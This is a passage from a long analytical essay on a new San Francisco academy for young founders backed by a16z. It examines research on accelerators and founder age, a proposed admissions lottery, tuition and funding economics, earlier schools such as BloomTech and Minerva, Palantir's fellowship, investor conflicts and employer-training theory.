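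Other studies mostly agree that good accelerators help their companies. Benjamin Hallen, Susan Cohen and Christopher Bingham compared companies that leading American accelerators had accepted with others they had narrowly rejected. They concluded in 2020 that many accelerators, though not all, improved their companies' prospects, and that founders gained mainly from weeks of intensive conversation with mentors and customers rather than from the accelerator's name. In the same year, Sandy Yu compared about 900 accelerator companies with similar companies elsewhere and found that the former closed earlier and more often, after spending less of investors' money. Yu reads this as a benefit, because founders learned sooner that an idea was bad. A count of successful companies would miss the similar benefit to a teenager who drops a hopeless project.

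The quality of the advice matters as well as the amount. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues randomly paired the founders of 100 Indian technology companies to exchange advice on managing people. Two years later, companies whose founders had talked to a peer with a formal approach, such as regular meetings and clear goals, were 28 percent larger than those whose founders had talked to a more relaxed manager. The academy will therefore have to find out which of its mentors give good advice.

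The academy's founders put even more weight on friends than on mentors, but the best evidence supports them less on this point. Harvard Business School divides each year's students into sections that take all their first-year classes together. Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier used this to test whether classmates who had already founded companies made others more likely to do so. In sections with more former founders, fewer of the other students started companies after graduating. Almost all of the drop came from companies that would have failed, so the former founders seem to have talked their classmates out of bad ideas. That is useful, but the academy's founders expect ambitious people who live near each other to start many more companies. Business students in their late twenties may also listen to warnings more than eighteen-year-olds do.

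Programmes for people of the academy's age have a mixed record. In 2010, Hessel Oosterbeek, Mirjam van Praag and Auke Ijsselstein compared Dutch college students who spent a year running a small company as part of their course with students at another campus of the same college who did not. The programme had no measurable effect on the students' self-rated entrepreneurial skills, and it made them less keen to start a business. A Swedish study by Niklas Elert, Fredrik Andersson and Karl Wennberg tracked, for up to 16 years, nearly 10,000 people who had run a company in high school, and found that they were more likely than similar classmates to start a real one later. But the Swedish students had chosen the course, so some of the difference may come from who they were.

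### Whether eighteen is too young

The success of Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, who both left Harvard, doesn't show how young founders usually do. Supporters of the academy can point to them, and Hindustan Times notes that people in Silicon Valley often cite their history to argue that young entrepreneurs shouldn't waste time in a classroom.

In a 2020 study, Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, J. Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda used US census and tax records to examine the ages of 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 and went on to hire at least one employee. Founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of those companies were 45 on average when they started. A founder aged 50 was about 1.8 times as likely as one aged 30 to build a company in that group, and founders in their early twenties had the lowest chance. Founders who had already worked in the same industry did considerably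 better than those who hadn't.

For an academy that wants to produce founders at 19, this is the most discouraging result in the literature. It fits better with Biyani's other aim of placing graduates in fast-growing companies, where they could spend ten years learning an industry. But the study compares different people who started at different ages, so a gifted teenager wouldn't necessarily do better by waiting. Someone who leaves a good job at 50 to start a company has probably found an unusually good idea, while many 20-year-olds try weaker ones because they have little to lose.

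The data also end in 2014, long before AI models could write software. The venture firm Antler reported in 2025 that the average age of founders of AI unicorns had fallen from 40 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. Mercor's three founders became billionaires at 22. This suggests that either people can now build very valuable AI companies at a younger age, or investors have become more willing to put a high price on young founders' companies. Azoulay and colleagues mostly measured success by growth in staff, whereas a unicorn's valuation is based on the price its latest investors agreed to pay.

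Antler's figure also covers only founders who succeeded. If ten times as many 20-year-olds started AI companies, there would be more very young unicorn founders even if each one's odds stayed the same or fell. Garry Tan's remark that Y Combinator is taking more founders aged 18 to 22 is a reason to think many more are trying. Y Combinator has two decades of records on founders, including those who failed, so it could probably work out whether young founders' odds have improved. At an average age of 29, the founders in Antler's figure are also still a decade older than most of the academy's first class will be.

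### A lottery among the finalists

The academy could find out how much it helps by admitting students partly at random. It would pick, say, 100 applicants it would be happy to teach, admit 50 of them by lottery and follow all 100 for years. Because of the lottery, the two groups would start out about equally talented, rich and ambitious. If those who got in later did better by more than luck could explain, the academy would be the cause. Many American charter schools already use lotteries when too many children apply, and economists have learned a lot about those schools by following the children who lost.

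Some of the 50 who missed out would go to Stanford, and others would join an accelerator or start a company alone. This doesn't weaken the test, because anyone deciding whether to accept an offer wants to know how the academy compares with what they would otherwise do.

The main difficulty is that the academy's classes are small. If it doubled a student's chance of founding a funded company from 10 to 20 percent, a comparison of 50 students with 50 others would detect the effect, by the usual statistical standard, only a little more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the academy would need about 200 people in each group, or four years of lotteries with classes of 50. An increase from 10 to 15 percent would still be a fine achievement, but detecting it as reliably would require nearly 700 people in each group, which would take until about 2040 at the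 present class size.

A measure that varies across all the students would show more than one that only separates a few founders from everyone else. For instance, judges could rate each person's best piece of work after a year without knowing who had attended. With 50 people in each group, this test could reliably detect a gain of about 0.56 standard deviations. Of the two later reviews of human tutoring, one found an average effect above that figure and the other found one below it. The test could therefore show whether the academy's teaching of its first class was outstanding, but it could easily miss a good but smaller effect.

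The other difficulty is that success can take many years to show. Field started Figma in 2012, and it didn't list on the stock market until 2025. Finalists who weren't chosen would have little reason to keep answering surveys for that long, and those whose companies had failed might stop first. The academy could reduce the problem by asking every finalist in advance for permission to check company registrations and earnings records.

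Biyani may also dislike letting a lottery turn away someone he thinks is brilliant. He could admit the 25 clearest choices outright and fill the other 25 places by lottery from the next 50 applicants, but comparing the 25 who were drawn with the 25 who weren't would provide even weaker evidence.

The method from Start-Up Chile needs no lottery. The academy would have to score each finalist, make offers in order of rank, and stay in touch with people just below the cutoff as well as those above it. This method would be less reliable than a lottery and need even more students, but it would cost very little and wouldn't change whom the academy admits. The academy has announced no plan for either kind of comparison, though it still has time to arrange one for any places left in January's regular round.

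## Whether it can work for more than fifty students and at full price

Even if the academy helps its first fifty students, it may not be able to do the same for the next five hundred. The founding class will pay no tuition and benefit from $42 million of investors' money, but the academy wants to charge students from 2028. Caplan doesn't think the model would work even for the top 5,000 students.

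### What a student would pay

For the founding class, the main expense is living in San Francisco. The median asking rent for a one-bedroom flat there was about $3,500 a month in late 2025, according to the listings site Zumper, so most students will have to share. A fairly careful budget of $1,800 a month for a room and $600 for food comes to $28,800 over the year. University of Austin's *Tuition and Costs* lists $16,623 for a twelve-month lease, excluding food, in a city with much lower rents.

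Wages from the summer co-op could cover more than half of this, though the academy doesn't guarantee that co-ops will be paid. Palantir, one of the founding partners, pays teenagers in its own fellowship $5,400 a month, and three months at that rate would come to $16,200 before tax. But the academy's calendar starts in September and has the co-op in June, so a student would need about $21,600 from parents or savings before the first pay cheque.

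The planned programme would cost far more. The figures below assume the same living costs and one paid co-op a year in both programmes.

| | Founding class (one year) | Planned programme (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition | None | $120,000 to $180,000 |
| Housing and food | About $29,000 | About $58,000 |
| Co-op wages, if paid | About $16,000 | About $32,000 |
| Cost after wages | About $13,000 | About $145,000 to $205,000 |
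| Travel money | $5,000 | Not announced |
| Compute credits | About $50,000 | Not announced |

The computing credits may be worth a little less than the $50,000 that most accounts report. Entrepreneur's *Want to Skip College for a Year to Learn AI?* says that sum covers computing credits "and other resources".

The tuition estimate comes from Roytburg, who reports that Biyani expects to charge between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. At Stanford, tuition alone is $67,731 for 2026-27, according to Hindustan Times, and housing and food bring the full price to around $90,000. Torenberg calls the planned programme "residential", so a price near the top of Biyani's range might include a room. If it does, the total in the table is too high by two years' rent.

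Many Stanford students pay much less than the advertised price. About half get need-based scholarships, and in recent federal data the average yearly bill for students on federal aid, including housing and food, was under $20,000. Stanford has for some years charged no tuition to most families earning less than $150,000. It has also covered housing and food for most families earning less than $100,000, though it expects students to contribute a few thousand dollars a year from their own work. A student from a family earning $90,000 could therefore probably get a four-year Stanford degree for less than half a year's tuition at the academy.

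Without federal loans, a student who can't pay would have to find a private lender willing to finance an unaccredited school. A ten-year loan of $150,000 at 10 percent interest would cost about $1,980 a month. Someone with a good job at a technology company could afford that, but a founder who takes very little pay for the first few years would struggle to.

### What $42 million can cover

The academy should have plenty of money for its first class. Suppose it employs 25 people at an average cost of $200,000 each and spends another $3 million a year on its building, events and everything else. That would be $8 million a year, or $160,000 per student, and the $42 million would last about five years without any tuition. Founding partners are supplying the compute credits, so the travel money is the only part of the student package that the academy clearly has to pay for itself, and it totals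 $250,000 for the whole class.

A school of 200 students paying $75,000 each would bring in $15 million a year. It could break even with 50 staff on the same pay and $5 million of other costs. It would then have one employee for every four students, compared with one for every two in the founding class. Most schools would be glad to have either ratio, so a small academy that charges full price looks financially sound.

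If a quarter of the 200 students received full financial aid, tuition revenue would fall to $11.25 million. The academy has no endowment to cover the difference, so it would have to find the money elsewhere or cut staff. Private American colleges now discount first-year tuition by more than half on average, according to their business officers' association. With a discount of that size for all students, the academy would have about $7 million a year in tuition to teach four times as many people as in its first year.

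A school of 200 would also be a disappointing investment for a venture capital firm. If a buyer valued the academy at three times its annual revenue, a plausible price for a for-profit education company, it would be worth $45 million, about as much as the investors have put in. To be worth $1 billion on the same terms, it would need about 4,400 students at $75,000 each. That is close to the 5,000 at which Caplan expects the model to fail. Roytburg quotes Biyani as calling the academy's bet "a big market opportunity", which suggests he hopes to grow. The academy could stay small and still satisfy a16z if the firm profited in another way, such as by investing early in the students' companies.

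### What becomes scarce as the class grows

With more tuition, the academy could hire more coaches and rent a bigger building, but its best-known attractions depend on people it doesn't pay. Sam Altman can give a talk to a larger class without spending more time, but individual conversations take more time with each added student. If one visitor spent half an hour with each student, it would take 25 hours for the founding class of 50, 100 hours for 200 students, and 2,200 hours for 4,400 students, which is more than a full year's work. In Chile, only about 60 companies received the mentoring that seemed to help.

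The co-ops have a similar problem. There are about 60 founding and hiring partners in total, so each would need to take about one student from the first class, three or four from a school of 200, and more than 70 from a school of 4,400. According to Hindustan Times, the companies will get early access to talent in return for their help. They have good reason to want early access to the fifty most impressive applicants, but less reason to want early access to the next few thousand, whom they could recruit from universities.

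A school can place more students with employers if it works at it for long enough. The University of Waterloo in Canada admitted its first co-op students in 1957. It now has more than 20,000 of them, works with thousands of employers, and has a large department to run the system. The academy could build something similar, but the a16z network would supply only a small part of it.

Growth would help students find co-founders, because a student who may not find a good one among 49 classmates has a much better chance among 500. Torenberg himself praises college for the number of people a student meets there, so the academy has a good reason to grow to several hundred students even if it never reaches several thousand.

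### Schools that waited for graduates' wages

Several earlier schools in or around San Francisco made similar promises, and most of them tried to replace upfront tuition with income-share agreements, under which a student later pays the school a percentage of their income for a fixed period. Usually the student owes nothing while earning below a minimum salary, and the total is capped. These agreements appeal to students because the school loses money if they don't find good work.

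MissionU, which Adam Braun announced in 2017, offered a one-year course in data analysis, taught mostly online with regular meetings in the Bay Area. Graduates who earned at least $50,000 a year would pay 15 percent of their income for three years, which comes to $27,000 for someone earning $60,000. MissionU raised more than $11 million from investors. In May 2018 the office-rental company WeWork bought it, hired Braun to help run a new primary school, and wound down the course. MissionU's first students had begun only the previous autumn, so it never found out whether their payments would have covered its costs.

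Make School came closest to the academy's plan. It began as a startup that Jeremy Rossmann and Ashu Desai founded in 2012 to teach teenagers to make games, and became a two-year college in San Francisco where students built software products and did internships. In the early years, students agreed to pay about a quarter of their salary for their first two years of work. In 2018 the school partnered with Dominican University of California, which let its students earn an accredited bachelor's degree in applied computer science. It still ran into financial trouble and closed in 2021, but Dominican took over teaching the remaining students so they could finish their degrees. The academy's students would have no such protection if it closed halfway through their course.

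Holberton School opened in San Francisco in 2016 with no formal teachers. Students worked through projects, helped one another and consulted mentors from technology companies. After finding work, they owed 17 percent of their income for about three years, up to $85,000. Holberton closed the San Francisco campus in 2020, after a dispute with the state regulator and the start of the pandemic. The company survived by supplying its curriculum and software to other organisations, which opened schools in places such as Colombia, Tunisia and Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its projects could be copied cheaply in cities with lower rents and salaries. The academy would find that harder, because its founders believe so strongly in being in San Francisco and meeting famous people there.

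Lambda School, which Austen Allred co-founded in 2017 to teach programming online, grew the most. Graduates who earned at least $50,000 a year paid the school 17 percent of their income for two years, up to a total of $30,000. The school raised more than $100 million, signed at least 11,000 income-share agreements and changed its name to BloomTech in 2021.

In April 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an order against BloomTech and Allred. The bureau found that the school had advertised job placement rates of 71 to 86 percent while privately telling investors about rates closer to 50 percent, and sometimes as low as 30 percent. The school had also told students that the agreements were not loans and had no finance charge, but the bureau found that they were loans with an average finance charge of about $4,000. BloomTech had said that it earned money only when its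 students did, but it had sold many of the agreements to investors for $7,000 to $10,000 each, often long before students found work. The order permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending, banned Allred from student lending for ten years, and required them to pay $164,000 in penalties.

A school that waits three years for its money needs a lot of cash in the meantime, and a fast-growing school needs more every term. BloomTech got that cash by selling its income-share agreements early. But the sales made it less dependent on whether students found jobs, which removed much of the incentive that had made the agreements attractive.

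Income-share agreements would suit the academy even less. At 17 percent, a graduate earning $150,000 would pay $25,500 a year and need nearly six years to cover $150,000 in tuition, which is five times BloomTech's cap. Graduates who followed the founders' advice and started companies would often have little salary to share. The academy would collect the most from those who took ordinary jobs at large technology companies, so students who planned to do that would have a reason to go elsewhere.

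### Free schools and the people who paid for them

Other schools have relied on donors. The French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel founded 42, a free programming school without teachers, in Paris in 2013. He pledged $100 million for a campus in Fremont, California, which opened in 2016. Applicants had to get through four weeks of intensive programming called the *piscine* (swimming pool). Those who passed worked through projects at their own pace and marked one another's work. Niel hoped to train as many as 10,000 people in California over five years. The campus closed in 2020, during the pandemic.

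42's Paris school is still open, and local partners run dozens of its campuses around the world. So large numbers of students can teach one another through projects, at least in programming, where a computer can test much of the work. But 42 leaves out nearly everything that makes the academy expensive. Its students learn from other beginners and a set list of tasks, without the coach, personal project and introductions to chief executives that academy students are supposed to get.

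The University of Austin stopped charging tuition in November 2025, when the investor Jeff Yass gave it $100 million. Students in good standing can now take the credits they need for a degree over four years without paying tuition, though they must live in student housing for the first two. The gift was more than twice what the academy has raised, and the university doesn't have to give Yass a return on it.

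Some much older American colleges combine study with work, as the academy hopes to. The United States has nine federal work colleges, where every student who lives on campus must work at least five hours a week or 80 hours a semester, according to WTOP News' *Attending a Federal Work College* (2026). At Kuyper College in Michigan, the wages go towards tuition, and supervisors assess students' work much as teachers grade a course. Colleges were already pairing coursework with farm or trade work in the 1820s, and Berea College in Kentucky started the modern version in 1855. Berea has charged no tuition for more than a century, but it relies on an endowment of well over $1 billion as well as on students' labour.

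Students' part-time wages can lower their bills but can't pay for a college's buildings and teachers, and work alone has not kept these colleges open. WTOP News reports that Sterling College in Vermont, another work college, ended its degree programmes in spring 2026. Antioch College in Ohio, which has sent students out to jobs for about a century, closed in 2008 and reopened in 2011 with help from alumni.

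### Minerva's slower route

Minerva is the most encouraging precedent. Ben Nelson, a former president of the photo-printing company Snapfish, started it with $25 million from the venture firm Benchmark, and its first class of about 30 students arrived in San Francisco in 2014. Like the academy's founding class, they paid no tuition, and Minerva's waiver covered all four years. Later classes initially paid about $10,000 a year, plus living costs. Minerva kept its price down by having no campus apart from rented residences. Students take all their classes as small online seminars and move together through several cities, including Seoul, Berlin and Buenos Aires.

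Minerva sought accreditation from the beginning. It operated under the accredited Keck Graduate Institute until it won its own accreditation in 2021, nine years after Benchmark's investment. By then investors had put in more than $100 million. Minerva also split into a non-profit university and a separate company that sells its teaching methods and software to other institutions. The university recruited worldwide but rejected nearly every applicant, and it had about 600 students in the early 2020s.

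Minerva's history suggests that a free first class can give a new school a good enough reputation to attract paying students later. But Minerva charged those students much less than the academy intends to, and it offered an accredited degree. Its history also suggests that ambitious new colleges grow slowly. With as many students as Minerva and a price of $75,000, the academy would bring in $45 million a year. That would make it a healthy business, but one worth well under $1 billion by the measure used earlier.

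### Palantir's fellowship

The academy's plan to charge tuition is also awkward because Palantir, one of its founding partners, already pays people of the same age to learn by working. Palantir launched its Meritocracy Fellowship in 2025 for high school graduates who weren't enrolled in college. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wanted new ways to find young talent, and the company turned the idea into a fellowship within a week, according to Fast Company's *Entry-level hiring is broken. These companies are completely reimagining it* (2026).

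Palantir chose 22 fellows from more than 500 applicants, Fortune (2025) reported. Applicants needed test scores good enough for the Ivy League. Some fellows found college unappealing, and others had not got into the universities they wanted. The fellows studied American history and "foundations of the West", then worked with Palantir's staff on technical problems.

At least one fellow, Matteo Zanini, gave up a place at Brown University, which wouldn't let him defer it, and a full scholarship from the Department of Defense. His friends, teachers and college counsellor all advised him against the fellowship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted on the blog zoozethehorse (2025).

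It is unclear how many of the 22 got jobs, and Palantir doesn't appear to have published a final count. Late in the programme, Newser's *Tech Giant Palantir Tests 'College Is Broken' Idea* reported no word yet on how many would stay. Briefly's *Forget college*, a summary of a Business Insider article, says the first class would produce "several" immediate full-time offers that December. Any fellow without an offer would have been looking for work or applying to college again after about four months at the company.

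Palantir was pleased enough to continue with a second class, which runs from August to December 2026. In 2025 it had offered fellows who excelled only "the opportunity to interview" for a permanent job, but its posting for the second class said that those who excel "will obtain offers". Fortune (2026) reported that the second class gets $5,400 a month. Palantir has also advertised a *UK Meritocracy Fellowship* for people leaving school in Britain.

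Palantir can afford to run its fellowship because it serves as a long job interview, in which the company gets some work out of the fellows and keeps the ones it likes. That makes the fellowship sustainable but keeps it small, since Palantir has no reason to train more people than it wants to hire. The academy hopes to offer a wider choice of employers and the freedom to start a company, which some students will prefer. From 2028 it will have to persuade them that these advantages are worth up to $90,000 a year, even though Palantir would pay them to join its fellowship.

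Palantir's fellowship also attracted only a little over 500 applicants, even though the company is well known and the places were paid. The fellowship was new, Palantir put it together in a hurry, and the test-score requirement and the political tone of the advertising must have discouraged many. Even so, that is no evidence that thousands of highly qualified teenagers are ready to pay elite prices to skip college.

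### What placements and coding courses do

Research on work experience is more encouraging for the academy. Researchers can test the effect of an internship by sending employers invented job applications that are identical except that some list one. John Nunley and colleagues did this with applications from fictional American graduates and found in 2016 that an internship raised the chance of an interview request by about 14 percent. Stijn Baert and colleagues later found a gain of almost 13 percent in Belgium. Gains of this size would raise a 10 percent chance to a little over 11 percent.

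Work experience also seems to raise pay. Shushanik Margaryan and colleagues studied German graduates whose degree courses had introduced or dropped a compulsory internship, so doing one depended less on a student's own ambition. They found in 2022 that an internship raised later earnings by about 6 percent. In all three studies, though, the internship came on top of a degree, so they can't show how much a co-op would help someone without a degree.

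Year Up, an American non-profit founded in 2000, provides the strongest evidence for the academy's basic design, a year of training that ends in a placement. It teaches technical and office skills to low-income people aged 18 to 24 for six months, then places them in a company for another six. In a trial, researchers used a lottery to decide which of about 2,500 eligible applicants to offer a place. Those offered one later earned roughly $7,000 a year more than those who weren't, and the gain lasted for years. Few training programmes have done so well in a randomised trial.

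Year Up has also grown to several thousand students a year. It cost about $28,000 per person at the time of the trial, and the companies that took interns paid more than half of that. But its students would otherwise have had poor prospects, so it had a lot of room to help them. A teenager who already runs a profitable software business will gain less from being taught how to behave in an office.

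There is little good evidence on coding bootcamps, the short private courses that promise to turn beginners into programmers. Most published results are placement rates that the schools calculate themselves, and BloomTech's case shows how misleading these can be. Many bootcamps have also shut down. Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, two of the best known, closed in 2017, and the education company 2U announced in late 2024 that it would stop offering bootcamps.

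Susan Athey and Emil Palikot ran a more useful test in Poland, with women who wanted to move into technology jobs. Two programmes had too many applicants, so the economists assigned places at random. In one, each woman had an experienced mentor, and the share who found a technology job within four months rose from 29 to 42 percent. In the other, which cost only about $15 per person, women completed practical projects to show employers, and the share rose from 20 to 29 percent.

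This supports the academy's belief in mentors and "proof of work". It is weaker support for charging $75,000 a year, because students may be able to get most of the benefit of a good portfolio for very little money. The Polish applicants were also adults changing careers, and many would already have had a degree to show alongside their projects.

### Who would pay after the first class

In the programmes that lasted, someone other than the student usually paid much of the cost. Berea draws on its endowment, and Year Up gets money from employers. Minerva is a partial exception because its students do pay, but it kept its price low and spent investors' money for years to gain the right to offer a recognised degree. Schools that depended on their graduates' future wages had to spend money long before they received any, and a bad year for hiring could ruin them.

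Accreditation makes it easier to charge a high price, but it can't make up for a lack of money. Make School closed even though its students could earn an accredited degree, and Sterling's degree programmes also closed.

These are few cases, and the pandemic contributed to several of the closures. Holberton and 42 both gave up their California campuses in 2020, and Make School closed a year later. These schools depended on bringing people together, and some might have survived without the pandemic.

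The academy is in a stronger position than most of them were at the start. It has more money than MissionU ever raised, a backer that could easily give it more, and far fewer students than Lambda. But it plans to match Minerva's high standards while charging several times Minerva's original price, and it hasn't announced any plan to become accredited. I expect that to work for perhaps one or two hundred students a year whose parents can pay.

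To reach many more people, or to admit them without regard to income, the academy would probably need its partners to pay, as Year Up's do. If the ten founding partners split full tuition for 200 students, each would pay $1.5 million a year. Google or Nvidia could easily afford that, but Biyani doesn't list money among the partners' contributions.

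## Who gains from the academy and what protects its students

The academy's investors hope to make money from it, and the companies that supply computing and advice expect something in return. Students can benefit too, but the academy hasn't published the most important terms. California's law on private schools will also protect the first class of students, who attend free, much less than a later class that pays tuition.

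### What a16z could earn

The most straightforward way for a16z to get its $35 million back is for the academy to become a valuable business. But a school of 200 students would be worth only about $45 million by the earlier estimate, and a16z would share that value with the other shareholders.

Investing in students' companies could pay far more. Suppose a16z buys 5 percent of a student's company at the start, and later investment rounds dilute that to 2.5 percent. If the company eventually reaches a value of $10 billion, the stake is worth $250 million, about seven times what the firm put into the school. Such companies are extremely rare, but venture firms depend on finding them, and a one-year head start on rivals in meeting a single such founder could matter more to a16z than all the tuition the academy ever collects.

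Infobae, citing *Forbes*, reports that having the students in San Francisco gives a16z preferential access to their promising companies. According to Inc. Russia, which doesn't name a source, the firm expects to invest in graduates' companies and to place some students in its existing ones. Biyani has said only that the academy will help students raise money if they want to.

Staffing those existing companies is worth much less. If all fifty students took jobs in the portfolio, they would fill about 0.3 percent of the 19,000 open roles that Biyani mentions. Recruiters often charge 20 to 25 percent of a new employee's first-year salary, so finding fifty people on $120,000 each might otherwise cost the companies about $1.4 million in fees.

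The firm has run programmes like this before. When it announced a school for cryptocurrency founders in 2019, its partner Chris Dixon said the firm wasn't looking for shares in participants' companies, according to The Block's *Andreessen Horowitz launches crypto startup school* (2019). By 2023 the school had become an accelerator that invested $500,000 in each company for a 7 percent stake. More recently, a16z told applicants to an eight-week media fellowship that it would be excited to welcome any company they later started "into the a16z family". It also runs the *College Talent Network*, which introduces students to its portfolio companies through events ranging from career fairs to private dinners.

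### Speedrun Alpha

The firm's most similar program to the academy is Speedrun Alpha, a fellowship for students and recent graduates that is part of Speedrun, a16z's startup accelerator. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Bets $180 Million on Newly Hatched Startups* (2025), Speedrun departed from the firm's traditional approach of waiting until a startup was making some progress before investing.

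Alpha publishes its terms. a16z pays $150,000 for 5 percent of a founder's company, which values the company at $3 million. The firm uses a SAFE, a short contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. It invests another $100,000 if the company raises another round within 18 months. It asks for a "pro rata" right, which lets it invest enough in later rounds to keep its percentage from shrinking, but it doesn't take a board seat. Founders get more than $1 million in credits for AI, cloud computing and software, and priority when they apply to the main accelerator.

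A second track is for people who would rather have a job. Over four weeks they do unpaid projects with Speedrun companies, which may then hire them. The firm expects about 40 fellows across both tracks in the group starting in January 2027. The academy's advertised speakers include Sam Altman, Dylan Field and Andreessen.

For an eighteen-year-old who already has a software company, Alpha looks like the better offer. It provides cash, which can pay rent, while the academy provides $50,000 of computing and a travel budget. But Alpha accepts only software engineers and requires founders to work on their idea full-time. The academy will take people who make films or prosthetic arms, or who don't yet know what they want to build. It could therefore introduce a16z to talented people a year or two before they are ready for Alpha. Nobody has announced a route from one to the other, but the firm's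 partners would probably mention Alpha to a promising founder they met at the academy.

### Who will own what students make

The academy appears to have published nothing on whether it or a16z will take shares in students' companies, own any of their work, or have the first chance to invest. It may not plan to ask for any of these. The Thiel Fellowship takes no shares, and the academy has a good reason not to ask for any because it competes with Stanford for students. Alternatively, the terms may appear only in the agreement that admitted students sign.

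The most worrying term would be a right of first refusal, which would let a16z match any other investor's offer. Other investors would then have less reason to spend weeks studying a student's company, because a16z could take any deal their research showed to be good. With fewer bidders, the student would probably get a lower price.

Something similar could happen without any contract. If a16z's partners watch a student work for a year and then decide not to invest, an investor who has met the student twice will wonder what the partners saw. Founders call this signalling risk, and it gives the student a reason to accept a mediocre offer from a16z rather than explain to other investors why a16z didn't invest. A student whose product competes with one of the firm's 850 portfolio companies may have this problem however good the product is. The academy could help by inviting many investors to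 see the students' work at the same time.

Investors and students also face different risks. Suppose each of the fifty graduates could start a company with a 2 percent chance of being worth $1 billion and a 98 percent chance of being worth nothing. An investor who owned 5 percent of every company would, on average, have one success, with a stake worth $50 million. Each student has only one company, and will probably gain little from several years of work except experience. So an investor may want students to take risks that a parent would advise against. Biyani's willingness to count a good job as a success is reassuring, as long as the coaches share it.

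The board may not settle such conflicts in the students' favour, because directors of a for-profit company answer to its shareholders. Andreessen is joining Torenberg on the board, according to Infobae, though Biyani has stressed that the academy is independent of a16z and told Bloomberg that this is why the firm's two names are reversed. Inc. Russia lists Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, among the individual investors, so at least one person has a financial interest in both the academy and Palantir, a founding partner.

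American copyright law gives the author of a program or a film the rights to it unless they sign them away or make it as an employee. Universities sometimes spell out who owns student work. According to Stanford Lean LaunchPad's *FAQ*, each teammate in this class on starting companies owns whatever the team develops and can continue the business without the others. The academy could easily publish a similar rule, and it would help to do so before fifty students start building things together.

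Co-ops are more complicated, because an employer normally owns what its staff make at work. California's labour code lets employees keep an invention they develop entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business. A student on a co-op at OpenAI could safely write a film script in the evenings, but might lose the rights to a cheaper way of running AI models.

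Ownership also matters for the data sets that Torenberg suggests students build from problems that AI can't yet solve. AI developers pay well for such data. If a founding partner used a class's problems to train its next model, the students would have done work that the company might otherwise have paid experts to do. The academy hasn't explained who would own the data or whether students would share in any revenue.

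### What the partner companies gain

The partners get an early look at fifty people they would otherwise have to find themselves. Those supplying credits may also gain customers. A student who spends a year building on one company's model learns how to prompt it and where it makes mistakes, and writes software that depends on it. If that student then founds a company, switching to another model will take time and money, so a supplier that gives away $50,000 of credits might earn it back from one successful startup. The academy has an advantage over most such schemes because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI make competing models. Students who get credits from several of them will find it easier to compare models and switch.

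Deming, the Harvard dean, is suspicious of what companies choose to teach. In August 2026, a month before the academy's launch, he discussed programmes backed by technology executives with Axios and argued that a company gains by training someone to do a very specific task its own way. Companies, he said, "don't really care about giving you skills that are valuable outside the company." A trainee might do well while the company wants them, then find that other employers have little use for their skills.

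The argument comes from the economist Gary Becker, who set it out in the early 1960s. He divided training into two kinds. *General* training, such as learning to program or write clearly, makes a worker more productive at many companies. *Specific* training, such as learning a company's internal software, helps only at the company that provides it.

Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value a year and earns the same amount, and $30,000 of training would raise their output to $120,000. If the skill is general, any competitor will pay a trained worker up to $120,000. The company must match that or lose them, so it never recovers the $30,000 and won't pay for the training. Workers have to pay for it themselves, through tuition or low wages while they learn. If the skill is specific to the company, nobody else will offer more than $100,000. The company can pay $105,000, keep $15,000 a year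 and recover its costs in two years. As Deming complains, companies left to themselves will therefore pay for the training that is least useful elsewhere.

The problem is worse in California, because state law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. This is good for students, who can finish a co-op at Anthropic and go straight to OpenAI. But it also gives each company less reason to teach them anything a competitor could use.

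### Why a company might pay for general skills anyway

Becker's prediction is too strong. German companies spend large sums training apprentices in widely useful trades, even though the apprentices are free to leave afterwards. In the late 1990s the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained how this could be profitable. Becker had assumed that competitors know what a trained worker is worth and will pay it in full. In practice, employers know much more about their own workers than competitors do, and changing jobs takes effort.

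In the same example, competitors might offer the trained worker only $108,000, because they can't be sure how much the training helped or why the worker is looking for a job. The company can match that and still keep $12,000 a year, so it recovers the $30,000 in two and a half years. An employer will pay for general training whenever the training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the pay other employers would offer.

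Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on German apprentices who had left their employers for compulsory military service. Because the army had made them leave, new employers had no reason to suspect that they had been let go for being weaker workers. These apprentices later earned more than those who stayed, as the theory predicts if employers pay those who stay less than they are worth.

Similarly, temporary staffing agencies in the United States often give people free computer training they could use at any office. David Autor, another economist, argued in 2001 that the training attracts capable people who want to learn, and lets the agency learn who is good before its clients do. He also found that agencies offering the training paid somewhat lower wages.

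This seems the best explanation of why a16z would pay to teach students skills that they could use anywhere. Even if those skills are useful to its competitors, the firm gains if the free year attracts exceptional people and lets it judge them before other investors can. So the students may get a good general education and still sell their shares too cheaply. From 2028 students would pay for themselves, as Becker expected people to do for general training, and the academy would have a stronger reason to teach what they want to learn.

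The number of partners is also a good reply to Deming. Palantir's fellowship serves one employer and favours "aptitude over skill", according to Pirate Wires' *Harvard is turning away teenage geniuses Palantir is hiring* (2025), so Palantir has to teach skills itself and can choose the ones it needs. The academy has about 60 founding and hiring partners. A course on Palantir's own software would be of little use to a student hoping to work at Stripe, and the other partners would have no reason to support it. Selling, raising money and running AI models cheaply are useful at nearly all the partners.

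They are less useful outside the technology industry. In 1995 the economist Derek Neal studied American workers who had lost their jobs when plants closed or companies cut staff. Those who changed industry lost considerably more pay than those who found work in the same one, particularly if they had spent many years in their old industry. Much of what people learn at work seems to be specific to an industry rather than to one company. Having sixty partners protects a student against being trained for Palantir alone, but a slump in technology hiring would affect most of the sixty at once. Deming's objection is therefore fairly weak as a criticism of the academy's range of employers and stronger as a criticism of its range of subjects, though a nineteen-year-old will have spent only one year on those subjects.

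### Why the free year probably needs no state approval

California regulates private colleges and training schools through its Private Postsecondary Education Act. The act covers private organisations that have a physical presence in the state and offer the public education beyond high school "for an institutional charge", meaning a charge students pay the school for their programme. Such a school can't open without approval from the Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education, unless the act exempts it.

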